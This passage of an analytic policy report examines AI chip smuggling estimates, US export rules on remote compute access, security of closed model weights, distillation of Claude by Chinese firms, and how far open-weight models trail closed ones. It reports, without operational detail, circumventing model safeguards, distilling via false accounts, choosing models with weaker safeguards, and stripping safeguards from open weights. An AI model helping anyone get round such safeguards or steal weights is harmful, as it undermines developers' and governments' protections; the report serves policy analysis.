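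Epoch AI estimated the amount of smuggled compute in two ways. First, it added up the chips that indictments and news reports describe as diverted or missing, then adjusted the total for false allegations and undiscovered cases. Second, it multiplied the number of sellers in China by the amount each was likely to sell. The table compares the results with estimates from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and from ChinaTalk.

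| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000–800,000 chips |
| ChinaTalk | to end of 2025 | 452,000 H100e | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, from diversion cases | to end of 2025 | 530,000 H100e | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, from Chinese sellers | to end of 2025 | 700,000 H100e | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Epoch AI, combined | to end of 2025 | 660,000 H100e | 290,000–1.6 million |

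These estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method for its count of sellers.

The main uncertainty is how much smuggling has gone undetected. The known allegations cover about 282,000 H100e. The true total would be about 350,000 if investigators and reporters have found 80 per cent of the trade, and 2.8 million if they have found 10 per cent, before subtracting any allegations that turn out to be false. Epoch AI's central assumption is 25 per cent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

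Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for almost 90 per cent of the alleged total. Smuggling may therefore depend on a few large suppliers, as the methamphetamine trade seems to have done in 1995, though large cases are easier to detect.

Little of this has been proved in court. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro, a server maker, with smuggling. The indictment describes $2.5 billion of diverted servers but explicitly claims only that $510 million worth reached China. As circumstantial evidence, Grunewald points out that the Bangkok firm that reportedly received the servers would have needed over 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity to run them, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred. In Singapore, the chief executive of the cloud company Aperia has pleaded not guilty to running a smuggling operation. A plea deal in another case, involving the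 company Hao Global, covers only 1,776 chips.

The research firm SemiAnalysis has published the highest figure for restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China, at more than 1.5 gigawatts (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026, *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*). The figure is based on a commercial model that tracks where every AI chip goes, so outsiders cannot fully check it.

Some of the supporting evidence comes from trade statistics in *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026). China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records the first place it ships the server to. The value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports sending to China, so most of these servers must arrive through other countries. Many are ordinary servers that anyone may sell, but those arriving through Indonesia and Malaysia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000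 each, which points to AI hardware. Nanos and colleagues estimate this trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. That is a much faster pace than the $1 billion in three months of 2025 that the Financial Times found, according to *Nvidia's flagship chips pour into China via gray channels* (Lee and Li).

The number of chips a gigawatt can power depends on how much electricity each chip uses. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* implicitly assumes one kilowatt per chip. The Super Micro servers would have needed at least 1.25 kilowatts for each of their roughly 80,000 chips, which lowers the total to 1.2 million at most. At 2 kilowatts per chip, a reasonable figure for Nvidia's newer chips once cooling is included, the total falls to 750,000. With the same mix of models as in the Super Micro case, 750,000 to 1.2 million chips are equivalent to 1.3 to 2.1 million H100e.

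The lower end is compatible with Epoch AI's estimate, which stops a year earlier. At Super Micro's prices, $11 billion would buy about 620,000 H100e. Adding that to Epoch AI's 660,000 gives almost 1.3 million. The earlier estimate of China's total compute at the end of 2026 assumed no new foreign chips. Smuggling on this scale would raise it from 3.1 million H100e to about 3.7 million.

### A small leak for Nvidia, a large one for China

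On Epoch AI's central estimate, smuggled chips make up about a third of China's AI compute but only about 3 per cent of the world's. Even if only 3 per cent of chips are smuggled, they can be a major source of supply for a buyer as small as China.

Smuggling still replaces only part of the compute that the controls keep out of China. Epoch AI's upper bound for all compute smuggled by the end of 2025 is 1.6 million H100 equivalents, a little over a third of the 4.4 million that China would get in 2026 alone at its former share of Nvidia's sales. Smuggled servers can also cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, so a Chinese company gets less compute for its money.

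### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed, a Singapore company founded in 2023, put Nvidia servers in South-East Asian data centres and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Those rentals were generally legal. American officials suspect that Megaspeed also sent some of its chips to China, which the company categorically denies.

According to Grunewald, Megaspeed had reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion, by November 2025. Nvidia audited the company late that year at the American government's request. It found about 86,000 chips and could not find the other 50,000. Nvidia said it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them told investigators that they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said that it had identified "substantially" all of the chips after visiting more warehouses, but it has not said how many chips were in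 them. Epoch AI's model gives a range of zero to 50,000 for the number of chips that reached China.

The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the next month, and American agents and Singaporean police inspected the company's sites. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. Singapore has looked into possible false declarations about servers exported to Malaysia. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) notes that the Justice Department's statement did not allege wrongdoing by Nvidia or Commerce officials.

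The case became a political crisis in November 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. He returned to the job by early December. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

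Nvidia's dominance made it easy to cut off sales to Megaspeed, which had no equally good supplier to turn to. It was much less help to investigators trying to find the chips Megaspeed already had.

### Renting chips abroad

BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, explains that a data centre could therefore serve customers in countries to which exporting the chips themselves required a licence. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* reported that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had "unfettered access" to foreign chips through the cloud. It also found that developers were building about 3 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in Malaysia.

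Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together provide almost half of China's AI compute. With Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025, that would imply roughly 400,000 to 600,000 H100e of rented chips, slightly less than the smuggled amount. Evidence that a Chinese company has used a banned chip often does not show whether the chip was smuggled or rented. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reported that researchers had found traces of Blackwell chips in Chinese AI models, but a developer could have trained those models on chips rented in Malaysia.

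Patel and colleagues would rather have Chinese companies rent chips abroad than own them, because American companies earn the profits and the US government can monitor the work and cut off access almost at once. Renting also gives Chinese developers slightly less reason to switch to Chinese accelerators. This is a good argument about chips, since the US government cannot switch off smuggled ones, but cutting off a customer does not take back a model that it has already trained and copied to its own computers.

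### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) brings large rentals under export controls. Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to any data centre abroad that provides significant compute to companies from China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A company counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. The bureau will decide applications case by case.

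"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's rated speed multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, less than 1 per cent of the computing power at Huawei's data centre in Horinger. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres count as one only if their operators link them to share work. This way of counting should restrict training more than everyday use, because training a large model requires thousands of closely connected chips, while smaller, separate sites can each run a copy of a finished model.

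An operator also needs a licence if it starts serving such customers after buying the chips, a change that a check at the time of sale would miss.

The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", which online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people. BIS considers them less of a security threat. The exemption will be hard to police because the same accelerators can train a recommender system or a language model, so enforcement depends on operators knowing what their customers are doing.

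Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Sales to American-owned companies are exempt if the exporter reports them. A large American cloud company can therefore expand in Malaysia more easily than a local rival, which leaves more of the region's chips with a few companies that American officials can supervise.

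BIS says that if a government tolerates evasion, it may respond with import restrictions or tighter chip licensing. The rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Trump administration never enforced.

AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) gives the deadlines for shipments and existing customers, and Morrison Foerster gives the other dates:

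| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | The rule takes effect |
| 21 December 2026 | Last day to complete qualifying shipments already on their way |
| 19 January 2027 | Public comments close |
| 17 February 2027 | Data centres already above the threshold need a licence to keep serving these customers |

Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can also lawfully build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. The rule may not prevent this, because BIS describes its new restriction as covering overseas data centres. In a letter a week before the rule took effect, senators asked the Commerce Department to deal with American subsidiaries of Chinese companies as well.

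### Giving the makers more responsibility

One way to deal with so many resellers is to put more checks on the few companies at the top of the supply chain. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires chip manufacturers and packaging companies to presume that an advanced chip is a restricted accelerator unless its designer has approval or they can show otherwise. The November rule gives them fewer ways to overcome that presumption. These checks should make it harder for another front company to order chips for Huawei from TSMC, but they don't stop a lawful customer from reselling Nvidia chips.

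Nvidia and the server makers could check their customers more carefully. In most of the cases Grunewald describes, a little-known company ordered far more chips than it had any clear use for and received them. Such orders should be easier to notice than a suspicious purchase of cold tablets, because they can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars. But sellers earn money by accepting them, and inspections can fail. One $120 million order was large enough to trigger an on-site inspection by Nvidia, yet Epoch AI counts its 2,400 chips among those allegedly smuggled.

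Location verification would let officials check where chips are after they are sold. In one version, a chip sends a signed reply to a server whose location is known. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server's request must be no more than 1,000 kilometres away. A Senate proposal calls for the Commerce Department to track chips to prevent diversion, though ABC News does not report the method.

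Such a system might have narrowed the dispute over Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips, but might not have settled it. A chip that is switched off in a warehouse cannot respond, so officials cannot distinguish it from a hidden one. Location checks also don't show who is renting a chip. To learn that, officials need data centres to identify their customers and the customers' owners, as the new rule requires. There are many more data centres than chipmakers, but the ones large enough to train leading models are expensive and use a lot of power, so they are easier to find than small resellers.

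Past enforcement has been lenient. In May 2026 BIS reminded exporters that they needed licences to supply chips to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world, a requirement that dates from 2023. According to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* (2026), data centres that might have received chips without the required licence could keep using them until further notice.

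### The cost to industry

AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the November rule. Some of that business may return once BIS starts granting licences. Nanos and colleagues cite a Korean report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four South-East Asian countries. Some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks have paused loans for related projects.

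Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis also object on broader grounds, arguing that American start-ups rely on open-weight models that Chinese companies develop on these chips, and that American hardware companies need Chinese suppliers and engineers. They would prefer tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier data-centre deals contestable, and companies that relied on the old advice about cloud computing may now face enforcement.

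During the Cold War, European companies responded to American re-export rules by looking for other suppliers. South-East Asian data centres have less opportunity to do so now, because Huawei cannot fill its existing orders. Nvidia can probably sell many of the chips elsewhere while high-bandwidth memory remains scarce. Operators that borrowed to build for Chinese tenants are at greater risk, because they must obtain a licence or find new customers by 17 February.

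## Closed model weights: few holders of a file that can be copied

Nvidia has to ship its accelerators to customers, some of whom resell them. The developer of a closed AI model can instead run the model on its own computers and sell access over the internet, so customers receive only the model's answers. Training a leading model also takes so many chips that few companies can afford it. Closed models therefore have few producers and no resale, which makes them well suited to input controls.

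A government can also cut off access to such a model quickly. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to its most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. By the next day, the company had switched both off for every customer to make sure it complied, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). A ban on chip sales, by contrast, leaves buyers with the chips they already have.

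### What a thief gets

The weakness is that copying the weights costs almost nothing, and the developer may not notice a theft. Nobody can be sure of getting every copy back, as with the centrifuge designs that Khan took from the Netherlands, and unlike the designs, stolen weights are ready to run.

The thief needs nothing more from the developer, but does need compute to run the model. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a one-terabyte model needs at least 13 of them. A criminal group could rent that many. Serving millions of users would take far more, so chip controls limit how widely a thief can use a stolen model, but they don't prevent its use for a few harmful tasks. A stolen model also gets no updates and will fall behind its successors, as Soviet copies of IBM computers did, though it keeps all the abilities it had when it was stolen.

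Weights are easier to guard than the knowledge of how to train them. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), weights can be kept in one place, while a training method may be spread across code, documents and people's memories, and an employee can sometimes pass it on in a brief conversation.

### Grading the protection

The usual scale for this protection comes from a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, which defines five security levels by the kind of attacker each should stop. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, a company at level 1 can keep out amateurs, while level 3 deals with cybercrime syndicates and insiders. Level 5 is for a company that a leading state has made a priority target. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from a co-author's company, says the report identified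 38 distinct kinds of attack, so a developer that defends well against most of them can still lose the file.

Level 5 is still a goal. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (Nevo, 2025) proposed a national programme to reach it, and the first revision of a detailed standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, followed in 2026. Even that standard offers only security that "could plausibly thwart" the most capable attackers.

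Developers seldom say which level they meet. In May 2025 Anthropic said it had strengthened security for its Claude Opus 4 model to a standard meant to protect against sophisticated non-state attackers. In November 2026 Amodei, who runs the company, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The delay was mainly to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend). Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he may extend it if progress is too slow.

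The delay suggests that Anthropic thought its existing protection was inadequate for the next model, though it has not said which attackers that protection would stop. A reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the company might simply have been between training runs. The evaluators Anthropic has given employee-like access may be able to check this, but most outsiders cannot.

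### Export controls on weights and on access

The United States first tried to control the export of weights in January 2025. The AI Diffusion Rule, better known for its limits on chips, required a licence to export the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, unless anyone could already download them. In May, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, two days before companies were due to start complying with most of it.

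The rule therefore provides no evidence of how well such a control works. It would have covered lawful transfers, such as a developer moving weights to a data centre abroad, and could have kept the file in fewer places, but thieves would have ignored the licence requirement.

The June 2026 order was the closest thing to a successor, and it went further by treating remote use of a model as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this unprecedented because it departed from the department's earlier advice on cloud computing. The order came after an American company reportedly warned officials that researchers could get around the safeguards and use the models' hacking abilities. It applied to foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, and one customer with staff in Canada sued.

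On 26 June the department let selected partners use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it withdrew the requirement for both models, 18 days after imposing it (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Anthropic had added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*. The head of the export-control bureau later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

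The order confirmed that the chokepoint exists, but Anthropic could not quickly tell foreigners from Americans, so a control aimed at foreigners cut off everyone. Haislip had a similar problem with buyers of pseudoephedrine.

### Learning from a model's answers

A rival can also gain from a closed model without stealing it. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". Developers routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic, which does not sell access to its Claude models in China, objects to Chinese companies secretly distilling them through false accounts and resellers.

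Anthropic has published two sets of counts in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) and *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). An exchange is one request and its answer.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
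| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not named | over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | not named | over 400,000 in 20 days |
| SenseTime | not named | no count |

The September figures total about 190 million, up from 16 million in February, though some of the increase may come from better detection. The figure for Alibaba had grown since June, when Anthropic told two senators about 28.8 million exchanges over six weeks, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*.

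In September three American security agencies made similar accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in an advisory. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the advisory describes distillation as the core of how these companies build models, and that DeepSeek's famously low training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the cost of data obtained this way. Later that month OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

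None of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the advisory. China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless and threatened countermeasures, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. The ministry also defended distillation as a common practice that American companies use too. *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) covers an earlier version of that complaint.

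Defending distillation in general doesn't answer the charge of using false accounts, but Chen and Li are right that outsiders have little to check. The counts depend on Anthropic's private records, and Anthropic has long supported tighter export controls. It argues that distillation hides how much Chinese companies depend on American technology, which would make the chip controls look less effective than they are.

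### How much ability is transferred

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a student model learns from a teacher model. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* estimates that the exchanges Anthropic attributed to Moonshot and MiniMax in February contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, the fragments of text that models process. That many tokens could meaningfully improve the later stages of training. Olmo 3, an openly documented model, used a set of 20 billion tokens for one such stage. But researchers have often found that training on a teacher's answers unexpectedly makes the student worse. The student's developer also still needs a capable model to start from and the chips to train it.

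An Anthropic experiment measured the value of the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. 许 reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* that a student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 per cent on a standard programming test, while one that saw only summaries scored 71.8 per cent. Hiding the full reasoning lowered the score by 8.6 points. These figures do not show how much the student gained overall, because they do not include its score before distillation, and even the summaries may have taught it a great deal.

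Anthropic found that distillation can help a student model gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the exchanges it trains on contain little about either. The teacher's safeguards against misuse do not carry over, so a student can be weaker than its teacher at most tasks and still be more dangerous to release.

In October Anthropic said that new defences had cut the data distillers collect by about 90 to 99 per cent (*Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, 2026). Anthropic can only measure the distillation it detects, so the true reduction may be smaller. The remaining data could still be large. At the length per exchange that Interconnects assumed, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges total 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. One to ten per cent of that is roughly 15 to 380 billion tokens, and the upper figure is about as much as Moonshot and MiniMax together had collected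 by February. But the new defences mainly protect the model's reasoning, so the remaining data may be less useful.

Defences against distillation cost money, because distillers are paying customers. Anthropic says it has turned away trillions of tokens of their business and given up meaningful revenue. A developer without these defences keeps that revenue, and may pick up the customers that Anthropic bans.

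According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to distil Fable's hacking skills before releasing GLM-5.3, but Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu's staff then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. When several developers are at a similar level, the chokepoint is only as strong as the least careful developer's safeguards.

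### How many companies can train such models

Chinese developers can also make progress without copying anyone. *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company barred its researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result. Tencent is also missing from Anthropic's lists and the American advisory. Chen and Li report that in the first week of September, its newest model was the most used on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. Usage partly reflects popularity and price, so this is only weak evidence of the model's ability.

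No official list of near-frontier developers exists. The count below includes companies whose best models appear to be within about a year of the leaders. It starts with the release of OpenAI's GPT-4, which no other company's public model matched at the time.

| Country | March 2023 | December 2026 | Companies in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 5 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI |
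| China | 0 | 8 | Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun, Tencent, Z.ai |

Some of these are judgement calls. Adding Xiaomi and SenseTime would bring China's total to ten, and France's Mistral is the most likely addition from elsewhere. A stricter test, such as being within three months of the leaders, might remove every Chinese company.

Thirteen companies is still a small number, only four more than the number of ephedrine factories, and only two governments have jurisdiction over them. Either government could probably restrain its own developers, but neither could control the supply alone. Several of the Chinese companies also publish their weights, so anyone can have a copy of their models. But the count may overstate how many developers could keep up unaided, since the American advisory lists six of the eight Chinese companies. If those six rely mainly on distillation,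 better defences against it could reduce the number of companies able to keep up.

### How long a lead lasts

Amodei writes that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. His policy views could bias these estimates in either direction, because a short lead strengthens his case for export controls but weakens his case for slowing down. On his figures, a six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but only an eighth to a quarter of the lead over China.

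Anthropic had a restricted model called Mythos Preview by early June 2026. It had not opened the model to the public and had seen no attempts to distil it, so guarding it seems to have worked. But by the end of September, Anthropic was warning that a competitor's model, GLM-5.3, rivalled Mythos at hacking. The competitor had reached that level by other means. The comparison is Anthropic's own, and nobody has shown how much of GLM-5.3's skill came from distillation.

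An American developer therefore probably keeps a given ability to itself for a few months before other American developers match it, and for up to about a year before Chinese ones do. China's lag in high-bandwidth memory is much longer, at three to four years. A successful theft of the weights would end the developer's lead at once. The new defences against distillation may lengthen the lead, and one commenter on StanislavKrym's post thinks they have already caused Chinese companies to start falling behind. The commenter adds that companies have more reason to steal the weights of American models once they can no longer distil them.

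## Open-weight models and the falling cost of a given ability

The Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August 2026, so nobody needs to steal them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, found the model better at hacking than any earlier open-weight model, as Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) note in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Z.ai can no longer restrict who uses the weights, as it could if it had kept them private.

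### What publication changes

When the US government intervened in June, Anthropic could switch off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for every customer in about a day. Z.ai cannot do this for the copies of GLM-5.3 that other people have downloaded. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the abilities a developer permanently gives up by publishing a model's weights: monitoring every user, banning dangerous ones, improving the safeguards on every copy and withdrawing the model. Anyone who holds the weights can also remove the developer's built-in safeguards.

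Users do not need the developer's cooperation either. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded an earlier Z.ai model from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and ran it on its own cloud servers. Commercial hosts also run open models for paying customers. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one host, Fireworks, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, about twice what OpenAI's service for developers handled at the end of March. A company can also adapt a model, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing its origin (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2026), so officials would struggle even to count the copies.

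Once a model's weights are published, the elasticity of outside supply in the dominant-supplier formula is practically infinite, because one file can serve every user. Suppose ten developers have models with the same dangerous ability, and nine refuse to publish. When the tenth publishes, everyone has the ability, and the other nine have only delayed its spread.

### Who publishes strong models

Concentration may still help one step earlier, because few organisations can train a strong model and fewer choose to publish its weights. The table lists leading publishers in late 2026 and gives model sizes in parameters, which are a model's individual weights. The sizes come from scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), Tunguz (2026), *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* and The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*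 (2026).

| Country | Company | Recent open-weight model | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Moonshot | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 2.8 trillion |
| China | Alibaba | Qwen 3.8, previewed July 2026 | 2.4 trillion |
| China | DeepSeek | V4 Pro, April 2026 | a little over half of Kimi K3 |
| China | Z.ai | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | 320 billion |
| France | Mistral | Large 4, October 2026 | 1 trillion |
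| United States | Amazon | Ergo, December 2026 | no figure |
| United States | Google | Gemma 4, April 2026 | 31 billion |
| United States | OpenAI | gpt-oss-120b, August 2025 | about 120 billion |

Counterpoint Research's *Moonshot AI Kimi K3 shockwave Chinese dominate open frontier models* (2026) found in July that no Western open model matched Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2. Amazon is trying to change that with Ergo, which passed 65 per cent of the tasks in Amazon's own coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85 per cent. But The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that a newer Kimi model beat Ergo on two other coding tests.

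This table lists about as many publishers as there were ephedrine factories, and China's government has authority over the strongest four. It could probably stop them from publishing new models. So far it has encouraged publication, telling the industry to build an open-source ecosystem with "international influence". However, the House Committee on Homeland Security relays reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Such a restriction would leave every existing copy in use, and Mistral and Amazon would still be publishing.

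Developers may also stop publishing weights for commercial reasons. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that Chinese open-weight developers will have trouble raising money as soon as late 2026, and that this will affect their models three to nine months later. Meta published the weights of Llama 2 in 2023, but its newer Muse Spark is available only through Meta's own service.

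### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI measures how far open models lag behind closed ones with its Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark tests into one score. For each day from January to late May 2026, it took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The open model met this standard if it won in at least 5 per cent of simulations that resampled the test scores. The average gap was four months, or six months if the open model had to have a strictly higher score.

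CAISI uses a method from school examinations, treating models as students and tasks as questions. Model i has an ability θᵢ, task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then compares the open model with earlier closed ones. In May 2026, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro level with OpenAI's GPT-5, which was about eight months older. The leading model at the time, GPT-5.5, scored 460 points higher on CAISI's scale, meaning its odds of solving a given task were about 14 times those of DeepSeek's model. If DeepSeek's model solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93 per cent of the time.

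Hacking ability has been tested the most. AISI gave models 70 short tasks and longer simulated attacks, one of which would take a human expert about 20 hours. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applied an Epoch AI index to GLM-5.3. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. That was the best result the security firm Irregular had recorded for an open model, though it was still behind the leading models.

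Three other comparisons estimate how far open models lag: yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026); *How far behind are open models?*, which uses 17 benchmarks; and a Mozilla report covered in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

| What the estimate compares | Source | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 on a general index, June 2026 | yaroslavvb | 3.4 |
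| Best open models on the ECI, January–May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Chinese open models, September 2026 | Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at hacking | AISI | 4–7 |
| GLM-5.2 overall | CAISI | about 6 |
| GLM-5.3 at hacking | Barry | 6–7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro overall | CAISI | about 8 |
| Open models on public benchmarks | *How far behind are open models?* | 4–6 |
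| Open models on private benchmarks | *How far behind are open models?* | 8–10 |

The trend is unclear. AISI's estimate for hacking fell from 6–10 months during 2025, while Epoch AI's overall estimate rose from three months to four.

### Why the practical gap may be different

Public benchmarks make open models look closer to the leading models than they are. DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about two months behind the leaders on tests DeepSeek chose, but eight months behind on tests CAISI selected before seeing any results. On an unpublished CAISI test of rewriting programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. On one public mathematics test, they scored 97 and 100. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, and a test on which every model gets a nearly perfect score cannot show much of a gap.

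A model can also be close to the frontier in one skill and far behind in another. Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at designing web pages and other user interfaces, which led Axios to run the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 performed significantly below the leading models at hacking.

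Closed developers do not always release their best models, so comparisons of public models understate their lead. Interconnects adds that closed models tend to cope better with unfamiliar work than open models with similar scores. In May, the best closed model in Epoch AI's data scored about 159 on the ECI. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. That 15-point rise is almost twice the 8-point gap between open and closed models in the first half of the year.

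But open-weight models can be much cheaper to run. One long simulated attack cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek's model about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus. Repeated attempts help most when success is easy to recognise, as it is with a break-in. A user who needs a particular task done also doesn't need a better model if a cheaper one can do it. Cloutier and colleagues judge GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding tasks that built Anthropic's business.

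### Reaching the same ability with less compute

Even if every current publisher stopped, more organisations would become able to train a model of today's standard. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe a model's performance p as

p = fₐ(fₕ(i))

where i is the money spent on training, fₕ converts money into compute and fₐ converts compute into performance. Better chips improve fₕ and better training methods improve fₐ.

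Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold fall each year. Epoch AI's data on individual models allow a rough check with more recent releases. Training compute is measured by the number of calculations.

| Earlier model | Later model with a higher ECI score | Fall in compute | Implied annual rate |
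|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 (2.1 × 10²⁵) | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 (3.3 × 10²⁴) | 6.4-fold | 2.8-fold |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 (3.3 × 10²⁵) | GLM-4.7, December 2025 (4.4 × 10²⁴) | 7.5-fold | 11.5-fold |
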